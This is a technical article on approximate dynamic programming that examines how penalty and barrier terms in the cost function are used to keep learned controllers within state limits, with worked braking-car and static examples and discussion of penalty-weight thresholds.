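# Keeping learned controllers within state limits by penalising the cost function in approximate dynamic programming

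## State limits, dynamic programming and the idea of a penalty

Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) is a family of methods for computing a controller, which is a rule that reads the current state of a machine or process and picks the next action so that the total cost over time stays low. Control engineers and reinforcement-learning researchers both use it, often under different names. Most machines also have limits that they must respect however much cost they could save by breaking them. A reactor must stay below a certain temperature, and a car must not hit a wall. Ordinary dynamic programming weighs costs, which are a matter of degree, and has no built-in way to represent such absolute limits. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the cost for breaking the limit, then run the ordinary method. This is easy to do and often works in simulation, but it is much harder to prove that the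 resulting controller will respect the limit.

### Costs, policies and value functions

The state $x_t$ holds everything about the system at time step $t$ that matters for its future, such as position and speed. The input $u_t$ is whatever the controller sets directly, such as a braking force or a valve opening. A model $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ gives the next state, and a policy $\pi$ assigns an input to every state. Each step incurs a stage cost $\ell(x_t,u_t)\ge 0$, so a policy that starts from $x_0$ runs up the total

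$$J_\pi(x_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ell(x_t,\pi(x_t)).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies a cost once for every step of delay. It is below 1, except in some undiscounted problems that set it to exactly 1. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a cost two seconds away counts at 82% of its full value if $\gamma=0.99$ and at 12% if $\gamma=0.9$. A small discount factor therefore makes the controller short-sighted.

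The value function $V(x)$ is the lowest total cost attainable from state $x$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, takes as the common root of several schools of control:

$$V(x)=\min_{u\in U}\big\{\ell(x,u)+\gamma V(f(x,u))\big\}.$$

The lowest total cost from the current state is the smallest achievable combination of the immediate cost and the lowest total cost from the next state. Given $V$, a controller only needs to compare the available inputs over a single step, and any input that attains the minimum is optimal.

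Two classical algorithms solve the equation. Value iteration starts from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Policy iteration starts from a policy, computes its cost from each state (evaluation), and then finds a better policy by minimising over one step with those costs in place of $V$ (improvement). Bertsekas illustrates both on a system whose state is a single number, $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$, with stage cost $qx^2+ru^2$ and no discounting. The value function there has the form $Kx^2$, so both algorithms only have to find $K$. If all four constants equal 1, each sweep of value iteration replaces $K$ by $1+K/(1+K)$. Starting from zero, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, converging to about 1.618. Policy iteration from the policy $u=-x$ gives 2, then 1.625, then 1.61804. Policy iteration converges faster because each round is equivalent to a step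 of Newton's method, which finds roots by replacing a curve with its tangent.

Few systems have a value function that can be computed exactly. For a robot with six state variables, the value function has no formula, and a table with 100 points per variable would need a trillion entries. Approximate dynamic programming estimates the function instead. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical procedure for systems that follow a different linear law (plus a constant) in each of several regions. The procedure samples a set of states and computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at each, using the current estimate of $V$. It then fits a new function to those targets by weighted least squares, and repeats these steps until the fit hardly changes. The fitted function, often a neural network, is called the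 critic.

A designer can derive a controller from the critic in two ways. One is to use a greedy policy, which performs the one-step minimisation each time the system reaches a new state. The other is to train a second function, the actor, to output a good control input directly. He and colleagues train an actor to save computation during operation, but this adds a second source of fitting error.

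ADP does not always need a full model either. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming For Linear Systems with State and Input Constraints*, Chakrabarty, Quirynen and colleagues (2019) run policy iteration on recorded states and inputs from a linear system $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$ without knowing the matrix $A$. They still assume the designer knows $B$ and already has a stabilising policy.

### Why a limit on the state is harder than a limit on the input

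A limit on the input is easy to enforce because checking it does not require predicting future states. The minimisation in the Bellman equation already runs over a set $U$ of admissible inputs, so if the brakes deliver at most 5 m/s², the search stops at 5. A trained actor may output something outside $U$, but the controller can project that output onto $U$ by replacing it with the nearest admissible input. He and colleagues do so with a small convex optimisation at each step.

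A state constraint is a limit on a quantity such as position, speed or temperature that must hold at every moment. These quantities depend on earlier inputs and the controller cannot set them directly, so by the time one nears its limit, it may be too late to prevent a violation.

A braking car is a simple example. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses one whose state is its distance $d$ to a fixed obstacle and its speed $v$, and which can brake at up to 10 m/s². Suppose instead that it can brake at only 5 m/s² and the obstacle is a wall. Stopping from speed $v$ then takes $v^2/10$ metres, which is 40 m from 20 m/s. A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s has not yet violated any limit, but even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall after 2 seconds at 10 m/s. With gentler braking it hits the wall sooner and faster.

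Viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within bounds, has names for the regions involved. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, build on two of them:

- The failure set contains the states the system must never enter. For the car it is every state with $d<0$, beyond the face of the wall.
- The viability kernel contains the states from which some control keeps the system out of the failure set for ever. For the car it is every state with $d\ge v^2/10$.

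The states between the two have not failed yet, but failure is already unavoidable. This zone is 10 m deep at 10 m/s, 40 m at 20 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s. Massiani and colleagues point out that, because of this zone, it is not enough to forbid any input that leads into the failure set at the next step. A car can obey that rule all the way through the zone until, just short of the wall, no input satisfies it.

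A useful rule has to refer to a set that is control-invariant, meaning that from any state in it, some admissible input can always keep the system inside. The viability kernel is the largest such set that avoids failure. The states with $d\ge v^2/5$, from which the car could stop with half its braking power, form a smaller one. A set can contain only viable states and still not be control-invariant. An example is the set of all states at least 40 m from the wall with speeds of at most 20 m/s. Each state is viable, but a car at exactly 40 m and 20 m/s leaves the set at once however hard it brakes, because it is still moving forward.

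The discussion so far concerns what some controller could do, and a particular controller may do worse. Suppose a policy coasts until the wall is 35 m away and then brakes fully. Starting from 50 m at 20 m/s, which is a viable state, this policy leads to a collision at about 7 m/s. For starts further out than 35 m, it is safe only at speeds up to 18.7 m/s. Chakrabarty and colleagues accordingly define their invariant sets for a fixed control law. Under that law, from every start in the set, all later states remain in the set and all inputs stay within their limits.

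Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region of any policy lies inside the largest region that any policy could keep safe, and their experiments show that it can be much smaller. One set of tests uses model predictive control (MPC), which solves a finite-horizon constrained optimisation at every step and applies only the first input. With a horizon of five steps (half a second), the controller reaches a state from which it can no longer avoid the obstacle. With ten steps, the safe region nearly fills the largest possible one. The car with weaker brakes needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so its controller would need to look about forty steps ahead to determine correctly whether that speed is safe.

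### What a certificate asserts

A certificate is a checkable proof that every trajectory from a stated set of initial states satisfies the constraints for all time, under a stated model. For the braking car one fits in a few lines. Let the policy be full braking until the car stops, and follow the quantity $d-v^2/10$. While the car moves, $d$ changes at the rate $-v$ and $v$ at the rate $-5$, so the quantity changes at the rate

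$$-v+\frac{2v\cdot 5}{10}=0.$$

A car that starts with $d-v^2/10\ge 0$ therefore always satisfies this inequality, so $d$ never falls below zero. The argument covers infinitely many starting states and unlimited time without any simulation.

The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. On a wet road where the brakes yield only 4 m/s², a car that begins braking 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at about 9 m/s. This does not contradict the proof, which assumes stronger braking.

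Smaller mismatches matter too, and there is one in the example of Yang and colleagues. They take the edge of the safe region from the continuous-time formula for stopping distance, which is $v^2/20$ for their stronger brakes. But their simulated car moves through each 0.1-second step at the speed it had when the step began, so it needs 5.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, while the formula gives 5 m. The difference hardly matters in a picture of the region, but the formula would be wrong if used to guarantee that the simulated car can stop in time.

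Simulations without a failure are a different and weaker kind of evidence, because they cover only the starting states that someone tried, and only for as long as the runs lasted. Yang and colleagues map the safe regions of their controllers by running an episode from every state, but if the state is continuous, this can only mean every point of a finite grid. Such a map cannot rule out a failure between two grid points. Random sampling can miss failures too. A policy that fails from one in a thousand starting states has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent random tests.

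He and colleagues use the stricter standard, counting a controlled system as safe in a set only if all trajectories that start there satisfy the constraints. They check this offline by mixed-integer optimisation, which searches over continuous and whole-number variables together. The check is possible because the system, the critic and the actor in their design are all piecewise affine, meaning linear plus a constant in each region. A general nonlinear system controlled by a neural network does not have this structure.

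### The constrained problem and the penalised problem

Dynamic programming can handle a state limit directly. At each sweep of value iteration, the minimisation considers only inputs that lead to a state from which the system can stay within its limits for as many further steps as there have been sweeps so far. For the weak-braked car at 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the first sweep excludes distances under 2 m, the second those under 3.95 m and the third those under 5.85 m. After forty sweeps the boundary settles at 41 m, one metre more than the continuous formula gives, because this car, too, moves through each step at the speed it had at the start of the step.

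This computation is minor with two state variables but becomes the main one in larger problems. Bertsekas, who formulated the problem in his 1971 doctoral thesis as keeping the state inside a "target tube", describes the preliminary calculations as substantial and says that designers ordinarily do them offline. For piecewise affine systems, He and colleagues report that the number of pieces in the exact solution grows exponentially with the state dimension and the number of constraints. The sets can also become non-convex, which makes the minimisation at each sampled state hard.

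Bertsekas mentions the simpler possibility of replacing the state constraint with a penalty or barrier function in the stage cost. The following comparison of the two problems uses $X$ for the set of allowed states.

| | Constrained problem | Penalised problem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise | $\sum_t \gamma^t\,\ell(x_t,u_t)$ | $\sum_t \gamma^t\,[\ell(x_t,u_t)+p\,\varphi(x_t)]$ |
| Model | $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ | $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$ |
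| Input limit | $u_t\in U$ | $u_t\in U$ |
| State limit | $x_t\in X$ for every $t$ | none |

Here $\varphi$ measures the violation. It is zero on $X$ and positive outside, and the weight $p$ scales the penalty. (A barrier penalty takes effect inside $X$, before the state reaches the limit.) Notation varies between papers. Massiani and colleagues maximise rewards and subtract a fixed amount $p$ for reaching the failure set, which is equivalent to adding $p$ to a cost. In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) work in continuous time, penalise distance outside the allowed set and write the weight as $1/\varepsilon$, so a small $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a large $p$.

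On any trajectory that stays inside $X$, the two totals in the table agree, because $\varphi$ is zero throughout. The optimal penalised total can therefore never be higher than the constrained one, as He and colleagues observe, and it can be lower only if the trajectory breaks the limit somewhere. If an optimal trajectory for the penalised problem never breaks the limit, it also solves the constrained problem. Whether the two problems have the same solutions therefore depends on whether breaking the limit can lower the penalised total. Massiani and colleagues ask for which weights the solutions of the penalised problem also solve the constrained one.

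Kim and colleagues start from a classical theorem that the penalised value function converges to the constrained one as the penalty weight goes to infinity. They warn that the theorem concerns only values. At any finite weight, the optimal trajectory may still leave the allowed set.

The theorem also assumes that from every point on the boundary of the allowed set, some input drives the state inward immediately. A car at the wall moving at 10 m/s has no such input, because the brakes affect its distance from the wall only by changing its speed. The same problem arises wherever a controller sets a force and the limit is on a position.

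Value iteration lets a penalty for being inside the wall restrain a car that is still 50 m away. If the iteration starts from zero, only states in the failure set carry the penalty after the first sweep. After the second, so do the states from which every input leads there in one step. The penalty spreads backwards by one step per sweep and reaches a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s after about twenty sweeps. Once the iteration has converged, the whole doomed zone carries a penalty, and a large enough penalty makes the greedy policy brake in time to stay out of the zone.

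*Adaptive Variants of Optimal Feedback Policies* (2021) describes this foresight as an advantage of the augmented stage cost over control barrier functions, which limit at each moment how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe set. The comparison assumes that the designer has the optimal policy for the augmented cost. A fitted value function provides this foresight only to the extent that the fit is accurate.

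The penalty on the present state is the same whichever input the controller applies, so it drops out of the one-step minimisation, as Kim and colleagues note for their own improvement step. It influences the policy only through the value assigned to later states, which the critic estimates in ADP.

The method is attractive because it requires few changes. *State Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Using LSTMs* (2021) adds a U-shaped penalty to the state cost and uses the new cost in its existing equations. The only other addition is a routine that steepens the penalty during training for as long as trajectories still leave the bounds. A penalty in the stage cost is common in constrained ADP, according to He and colleagues, and the 2026 method of Kim and colleagues still takes this approach, training neural networks by policy iteration on a penalised problem.

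A bounded penalty in a discounted problem also keeps every value finite. The constrained problem has no solution from 30 m and 20 m/s, so its value there is infinite, which no regression can fit. In the penalised problem, the value at that state is finite and the available inputs can still be ranked.

In *State Constraints and Safety Consideration*, Li (2023) lists the penalty method as one of three basic approaches, alongside Lagrange multipliers and feasible descent directions, and argues that a learning method must find the optimal policy and its feasible working region together. Plain penalised learning returns a policy but not its region, which is the first thing a certificate must specify. He and colleagues write that their own penalised policy would need a critic and actor with no approximation error, infinitely many iterations and an infinite penalty weight to respect every constraint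 from every feasible start.

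## Choosing the form of the penalty

The penalised problem leaves open the choice of $\varphi$, the function that converts a state into a penalty. Depending on its shape, the optimal behaviour under the penalty may meet the limit exactly, stop short of it or exceed it slightly. A static problem with one variable shows most of these differences.

### Six penalties on one static problem

The problem is to minimise $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x\le 1$. The minimum is at $x=2$ without the limit and at $x=1$ with it, where the cost is 1. From $x=1$, a small violation would reduce the cost at a rate of 2 per unit of $x$, and this rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. In the table, $v=\max(0,x-1)$ is the size of the violation.

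| Penalty | Added term | Where the minimum lies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | $p$ if $x>1$, otherwise 0 | $x=2$ if $p<1$; $x=1$ if $p>1$ |
| Linear | $p\,v$ | $x=2-p/2$ if $p<2$; $x=1$ if $p\ge 2$ |
| Quadratic | $p\,v^2$ | $x=1+1/(1+p)$ |
| Logarithmic barrier | $-\mu\ln(1-x)$ | $x=1-s$ with $2s(1+s)=\mu$ |
| Reciprocal barrier | $\mu/(1-x)$ | $x=1-s$ with $2s^2(1+s)=\mu$ |
| Bounded distance penalty | $p\,v/(1+v)$ | between 1.5 and 2 if $p<2.25$; $x=1$ if $p>2.25$ |

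The linear penalty is exact, meaning that a finite weight makes its minimum coincide with the constrained one. Its slope jumps from 0 to $p$ at the limit, and once $p$ reaches the multiplier, 2, any violation adds more penalty than it removes from the original cost. The quadratic penalty's slope starts from zero at the limit, so a small violation adds almost no penalty, and the minimum always includes some violation. Raising the weight from $p=9$ to $p=99$ shrinks the violation from 0.1 to 0.01 but makes the problem harder to solve numerically. At $p=99$ the cost curves a hundred times more sharply outside the limit than inside, so a gradient step short enough to be stable outside is far too short for quick progress inside.

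The fixed charge is also exact, and becomes exact at a lower weight, but a gradient search cannot use it because the charge is flat on both sides of the jump. A search that starts from $x=1.5$ moves to $x=2$ and stays there however large $p$ is.

Barriers approach the limit from inside, and a smaller weight makes them a better approximation. The logarithmic barrier stops about 0.048 short of the limit with $\mu=0.1$ and about 0.005 short with $\mu=0.01$. The reciprocal barrier stops farther away, 0.20 short at $\mu=0.1$. A designer can therefore reduce the weight over time. *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (2026) does this continuously while the system runs, although it places the barrier on a stability condition instead of a state limit. The result is in general still suboptimal.

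The bounded distance penalty never exceeds $p$, which caps the values a critic has to fit. However, its slope shrinks with distance, falling to 1% of its initial size nine units beyond the limit. At weights between 2 and 2.25, $x=1$ is a local minimum, but there is a lower one more than half a unit outside the limit. The difference between the weights that the linear and bounded penalties need grows when breaking the limit saves more. If the unconstrained optimum moves from 2 to 11, the linear penalty becomes exact at $p=20$, while the bounded one needs about 110.

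### What changes when the system moves

Now suppose that the input shifts the state, $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and that each step costs $(x_t-2)^2+u_t^2$, with the same limit. The optimal controller for the quadratic penalty brings the state to rest where the state part of the cost, including the penalty, is lowest, at $1+1/(1+p)$. With $p=99$, the state stays 0.01 above the limit indefinitely. A designer can remove this violation by constraint tightening, which means training against a stricter limit than the real one. Here, a limit of about 0.99 moves the resting point to 1. With a linear penalty, the state rests at 1 for any $p\ge 2$, although systems with momentum generally need different weights from those suggested by the static problem.

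A fixed penalty for entering the failure set is the same whether a car touches the wall at 1 m/s or hits it at 20 m/s. The stage cost is also the same one centimetre from the wall as a hundred metres away, so it provides no warning. Value iteration carries the penalty backwards, as the previous section described, but the resulting value function jumps at the edge of the doomed zone, and a smooth critic can only approximate a jump. A method that learns from trial runs can learn about the penalty only by crossing the limit.

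Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered this lack of slope in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*. Their controller maximises rewards, with a fixed penalty for breaking a state limit and a fixed bonus for reaching its target. Either event ends the run. They prove that, for a noiseless system and weights in stated ranges, the optimal policy solves the original constrained problem. The theorem requires dropping the "guidance" term, which rewards progress towards the target, and they call the resulting set-up impractical because the rewards become too sparse to learn from.

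Their remedy is to train on easier problems first. The controller learns to arrive as fast as possible without the state limit, then with it, and only then to minimise the actual cost, starting each time from the policy it already has. The first two stages allow some guidance, with a weight below

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma^{T}(1-\gamma)^2}{2\rho\,(1-\gamma^{T})},$$

where $\alpha$ is the bonus, $T$ the longest permitted run and $\rho$ a bound on the size of the guidance term. For $\gamma=0.99$, $T=100$ and $\rho=1$, this comes to about 0.00003 of the bonus. The proof therefore permits a slope, but a very faint one.

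Barriers provide a warning by raising the cost of safe states, which changes the task. If the best operating point lies on the limit, as it does for a car that should drive at exactly the speed limit, a barrier keeps the system from ever reaching it.

A barrier also has no sensible value beyond the limit, where a disturbance or an untrained policy can easily take the system. If the limit is $x=1$, then at $x=1.5$ the logarithm $\ln(1-x)$ is undefined and the reciprocal $1/(1-x)$ equals −2, a negative penalty that rewards the violation if the code doesn't check for it. Squaring the reciprocal makes the penalty positive, but it then shrinks as the violation grows, from 4 at $x=1.5$ to 0.01 at $x=11$.

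*Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021) first defines its logarithmic barrier as infinite outside the allowed set. Gradient-based learning cannot work with infinite costs, so the paper replaces the logarithm with a finite, differentiable function within a small distance $\kappa$ of the limit and everywhere beyond it. One suitable choice is the parabola that matches the logarithm's value, slope and curvature at distance $\kappa$.

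Such a relaxed barrier acts as an ordinary penalty near the limit, so the minimum of the penalised cost can lie outside the limit. In the static problem with $\mu=0.1$ and this parabola, the minimum lies 0.048 inside the limit for $\kappa=0.01$, exactly on it for $\kappa=0.1$, and 0.22 beyond it for $\kappa=0.2$.

A penalty on the sampled state also does not cover violations that occur between samples. At 20 m/s, a car travels 2 m during each 0.1-second control step. If an obstacle is 1 m thick, the car can be in front of it at one step and behind it at the next, and the sum of stage costs then includes no penalty for the collision. This can happen even with a barrier that is infinite throughout the obstacle.

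### Limits with holes in them

The examples so far have a single threshold. A robot that must avoid an obstacle has an allowed region with a hole in it, and such a region is not convex, because the straight line between two allowed points can cross the obstacle. He and colleagues describe these regions as unions of polyhedra. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy several linear inequalities at once, $E_i x\le g_i$, and a state is allowed if it lies in at least one of them. Their penalty is

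$$P(x)=p\,\min_i\,\max\big\{0,\ (E_ix-g_i)_1,\ \dots,\ (E_ix-g_i)_{m_i}\big\}.$$

For each polyhedron, the maximum picks out the inequality that the state violates most, and is zero if there is none. The minimum then selects the polyhedron that the state comes closest to satisfying. (A second version adds up the violations within each polyhedron instead of taking the largest.)

For example, a square obstacle might cover positions from −1 to 1 in both directions. The free space is then the union of four half-planes, one beyond each side. At the point (0.5, 0.2), the distances to the left, right, lower and upper sides are 1.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. The smallest is 0.5, so the penalty is $0.5p$ and falls fastest towards the right. The penalty forms a pyramid over the obstacle, with its peak at the centre.

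This form has the advantage of keeping the value function piecewise affine. He and colleagues assume that the system is continuous and piecewise affine, and that the stage cost uses absolute values or maxima of the state and input variables instead of squares. The penalty is also piecewise affine, because it consists only of minima and maxima of linear terms. If the current value function is piecewise affine too, then evaluating it at the next state and adding the stage cost and penalty gives a piecewise affine function of state and input together. Minimising over the input preserves this property, because the best input lies at a corner of some linear piece and shifts linearly with the state until another corner becomes optimal. By induction, if the initial value function is continuous and piecewise affine, every sweep of value iteration produces a function that is too.

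A quadratic penalty would introduce curved pieces. A logarithmic barrier would also introduce them and would go to infinity, and He and colleagues avoid it for both reasons.

Knowing the shape helps with the choice of critic, because neural networks built from rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input, compute exactly this kind of function. The minimisation at each sampled state then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which branch and bound can solve globally. The pyramid makes a global solution important, since a local search that starts inside the obstacle may leave it on the wrong side. He and colleagues test the design on a pendulum between elastic walls.

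The penalty can also apply to either the current state or the next one. The common method penalises the current state for violating the limits, so the critic needs training samples from outside the allowed region. The alternative from He and colleagues penalises the next state, as part of the cost-to-go. Both versions assign the same value to every allowed state, but the second can take its samples from the much smaller set of states that can remain within the limits for the number of steps considered so far. However, it requires the same demanding computation of sets as the constrained problem, so they recommend the common method for large systems.

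Linear terms do not always make the penalty exact. He et al. use the exact-penalty theorem only for a linear system whose allowed set is a single polyhedron.

### Barrier costs in approximate dynamic programming

Kushwaha and Biron (2025) recount in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that designers added barrier functions to costs long before control engineers used them to define safe sets. Control barrier functions, by contrast, restrict the input directly. ADP still adds barrier functions to the cost, with some adjustments.

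One adjustment is necessary because many of these problems run for ever without discounting. If the barrier is positive at the target, a system that rests there still accumulates cost without end, and every policy has an infinite total. Cohen and Belta (2020), in *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by $h(x)\ge 0$ and use the barrier

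$$B(x)=\frac{s(x)}{h(x)},$$

where $s$ is a smooth function between 0 and 1 that switches the barrier on only near the boundary and equals zero at the target.

*Off-Policy Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based Constrained Robust Optimal Control* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a logarithmic penalty. For the limit $|x|<2$, the penalty is $\ln\big(4/(4-x^2)\big)$, which is zero at the origin, multiplied by $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the limit. The penalty is about 0.14 at $x=1$ and 2.3 at $x=1.9$, so it interferes little with normal operation in the middle of the range.

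Other designs put the barrier into the system's equations. According to Li and colleagues, earlier ADP work replaced each limited variable with one that goes to infinity at the limit, which works for rectangular regions but not for every shape. A more flexible design keeps the original variables and adds a barrier state, $z$, whose value follows the barrier function. The controller then has to keep $z$ bounded.

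Moving the barrier into the dynamics seems equivalent to adding the squared barrier to the cost, but it can work better in a method that improves a trajectory through repeated quadratic approximations. *Safety Embedded Differential Dynamic Programming Using Discrete Barrier States* (2021) gives two reasons: the move removes local non-convexity from the cost, and the controller can react to the exact barrier value instead of a quadratic estimate. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026) applies the idea to ADP. It trains an actor and a critic on a bounded region of the enlarged state space and assumes that the fitting errors there are bounded and that the value function is continuously differentiable.

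### Does a bounded cost imply safety?

All these designs rely on the same argument. A barrier is infinite at the limit, so a trajectory whose cost stays bounded cannot have reached the limit. Li and colleagues claim that the state stays in the safe region if it starts there and the cost remains bounded. Cohen and Belta give a proof, assuming that the state starts inside the safe set and that a smooth value function $V$ solves the continuous-time Bellman equation. Along an optimal trajectory, $V$ can only decrease. If the trajectory approached the boundary, the barrier $B$ would go to infinity and so would $V$, which is a contradiction.

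The argument depends mostly on the assumption that $V$ is finite at the starting state. The weak-braked car at 30 m and 20 m/s is still inside the safe set but can no longer avoid leaving it. With a reciprocal barrier, its cost is infinite, so no finite $V$ exists there. Assuming a finite initial cost therefore means assuming that the starting state is viable, which is often the hardest thing to establish.

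An infinite $B$ also does not always make $V$ infinite, because $V$ adds up $B$ over time and the system may spend very little time near the limit. For the reciprocal barrier it does if the system's speed is bounded. A state that will touch the boundary in $\tau$ seconds and approaches at no more than $c$ metres per second is at most $c\tau$ metres away, so the penalty is at least $1/(c\tau)$ (with $s=1$), and the integral of $1/\tau$ down to zero is infinite.

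The logarithm grows too slowly to make the total penalty infinite when a state reaches its limit. If a state moves from 0 to the limit at 2 with unit speed, Li and colleagues' penalty term adds up to only $4-4\ln 2$, or about 1.23, even without the factor that reduces it further. Their definition avoids the problem by requiring the penalty at each moment, not just the total, to remain bounded along every solution. But that requirement is the safety property itself, so the argument assumes what it should prove.

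In discrete time, a logarithmic barrier is enough to establish that the sampled states stay within the limit. The total cost sums over every sampled state, so if the barrier is infinite on and beyond the limit, a finite total means that every sample lies inside. *Robust Learning-based Predictive Control for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2019) uses this argument with logarithmic barriers to conclude from a finite value function that the variables stay in the interior. The argument does not cover the motion between samples, which is when the car passed through the thin obstacle.

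The value function in Cohen and Belta's example is also not smooth. A point in the plane, whose velocity is chosen directly, must reach a target without entering a disc. From behind the disc it can pass on either side, and the value function has no gradient where the better side changes. The proposition therefore does not cover this example. Its safety claim can still be proved for the reciprocal barrier, because the integral argument above requires only a finite cost.

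The last premise is that the solution is exact, but ADP only approximates it. Cohen and Belta's critic combines a weighted sum of bounded functions with a modified barrier, $s(x)/(h(x)+a)$, where $a$ is a positive constant. This term is at most $1/a$ at the boundary, so the learned value function is finite there, although the argument requires it to be infinite. They also assume that the difference between the true value function and the weighted sum is bounded. Since the true value function is infinite at the boundary, this assumption can hold only in a region some distance from the boundary. They state a safety theorem for the learned controller, under further conditions on the learning gains and the size of the region, but omit the proof for lack of space.

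Their evidence for the learned controller is a 25-second simulation in which it stayed out of the disc and converged to the target. The comparison controller, which solved a small optimisation problem with a control barrier function at each step, also stayed out of the disc but did not converge to the target. Cohen and Belta later combined the two approaches in *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions* (2023), learning the value function while a control barrier function enforced safety.

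One could try to apply the bounded-cost argument directly to the learned policy, without reference to the optimal one. *Adaptive Variants of Optimal Feedback Policies* allows this in convergence proofs if the policy's own total cost is finite throughout the operating region. With a barrier in the cost, however, that condition is no easier to verify than safety, because proving that the learned policy has a finite reciprocal-barrier cost from every start would already prove that it never reaches the limit.

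### Rewarding a margin inside the limit

A recent alternative gives the controller a small, capped reward for staying inside and changes smoothly to a charge outside. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the function

$$\varphi(y)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } y\ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{y/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } y<0,\end{cases}$$

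where $y$ is the amount by which the controller exceeds its limit. Outside, the charge is linear. Inside, it is negative and levels off at $-\alpha$, so there is little to gain from retreating far from the limit. A straight line continued into the interior would reward retreat without end, and the controller might never pursue its goal. The slope is continuous at the limit, unlike that of the plain linear penalty, and unlike a barrier the function has a finite value everywhere.

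Hazra and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that should run fast without exceeding a speed limit. They report higher returns than with a logarithmic or plain linear penalty, and attribute the difference to the abrupt change of slope in the older methods. Two other algorithms achieved higher returns on two of the four robots but violated the constraint. In all these experiments $y$ refers to an expected total over a whole run, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which limits that total rather than each state. The budget was 25 per run, so a policy could stay within it and still exceed the speed limit at times.

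They also state a theorem that the policies converge to a solution of the constrained problem whenever the weight is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. The static example does not support this. Its multiplier is 2, and with $p=2$ the minimum lies at the limit. With $p=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$ it lies 0.24 inside, because a larger weight increases the reward for a margin as well as the penalty for a violation. Their separate bound on the worst-case error fits the example better, since it contains a term proportional to both the weight and $\alpha$. The plain linear penalty has no slope inside the limit, so in the static problem its minimum stays at the limit for any weight above 2. With the smooth version, a weight that is too large also moves the solution.

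## How large the penalty weight must be

In the static problem, a fixed penalty for breaking the limit became exact once it exceeded 1, the most that a violation could reduce the cost. In a dynamic system, the penalty comes after the decision that made it unavoidable, so discounting shrinks it. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite weight is still enough if every doomed state (one from which failure is unavoidable) leads to failure within a bounded time. For any weight above a threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure from all viable states and is also optimal for the constrained problem.

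### Deriving the threshold

The theorem concerns a fixed penalty $p$, added once when the state enters the failure set, after which the run ends and no further costs accrue. In the continuous-time version, a cost at time $t$ has weight $e^{-t/\tau}$, so a small $\tau$ gives little weight to later costs. With one-second steps, the discount factor would be $\gamma=e^{-1/\tau}$. Stage costs are bounded and may be negative, representing gains. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest total cost that a safe policy can achieve from a viable state $x$, and $V_p(x)$ the lowest penalised total cost from any state $x$.

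The first step is to find a condition under which leaving the viability kernel never pays. It is enough that even the cheapest doomed state costs more than the most expensive viable one:

$$\inf_{x\ \text{doomed}}V_p(x)\;>\;\sup_{x\ \text{viable}}V(x).$$

If a policy starts from a viable state and eventually fails, its trajectory has a last moment inside the kernel. A second policy can behave identically until just before that moment and then switch to the best safe behaviour. Both accumulate the same cost up to the switch. Afterwards the failing policy incurs at least the left-hand side and the safe one at most the right-hand side. Discounting multiplies both amounts by the same factor, however late the switch occurs, so the safe policy has a strictly lower total cost and the failing one cannot be optimal. Every optimal policy is therefore safe, and it is also optimal for the constrained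 problem because the penalised and ordinary totals agree on safe trajectories.

The second step is a lower bound on the cost of a doomed state. Let $T$ be the longest time for which any policy can postpone failure from such a state, and $c$ the lowest running cost per second there. Failing after $s$ seconds then costs at least

$$c\tau\,(1-e^{-s/\tau})+p\,e^{-s/\tau}=c\tau+(p-c\tau)\,e^{-s/\tau}.$$

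If $p\ge c\tau$, this amount falls as $s$ grows, because a later penalty counts for less. The lowest-cost way to fail is then to delay failure for the full time $T$.

The last step combines the two. With $M$ for the highest constrained cost of any viable state, the condition holds whenever $p$ exceeds

$$p^*=(M-c\tau)\,e^{T/\tau}+c\tau.$$

Any larger weight also works, because the cost of doomed states rises with $p$ and $M$ does not depend on $p$. Above the threshold, the values of viable states stop changing with $p$, while those of doomed states rise without limit. This gap makes it possible to recover the safe set from the value function.

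The formula needs correcting when running costs in the doomed zone are so high that $c\tau$ exceeds $M$. The lowest-cost failure may then be an immediate one, with cost $p$, so the weight must exceed $M$ instead. When costs are non-negative, as is usual in control, a designer can avoid this complication by setting $c=0$, which gives the simpler and more cautious threshold $M e^{T/\tau}$.

### A robot on a shelf

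Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the stage cost favours failure. A robot on a shelf of length $L$ can drive in either direction at speed $v$ or stand still. The stage cost is 1 per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where the robot can rest at zero cost. If the robot drives over the ledge, it falls for $T$ seconds, with a stage cost of $-1$ per second, until it hits the ground and breaks.

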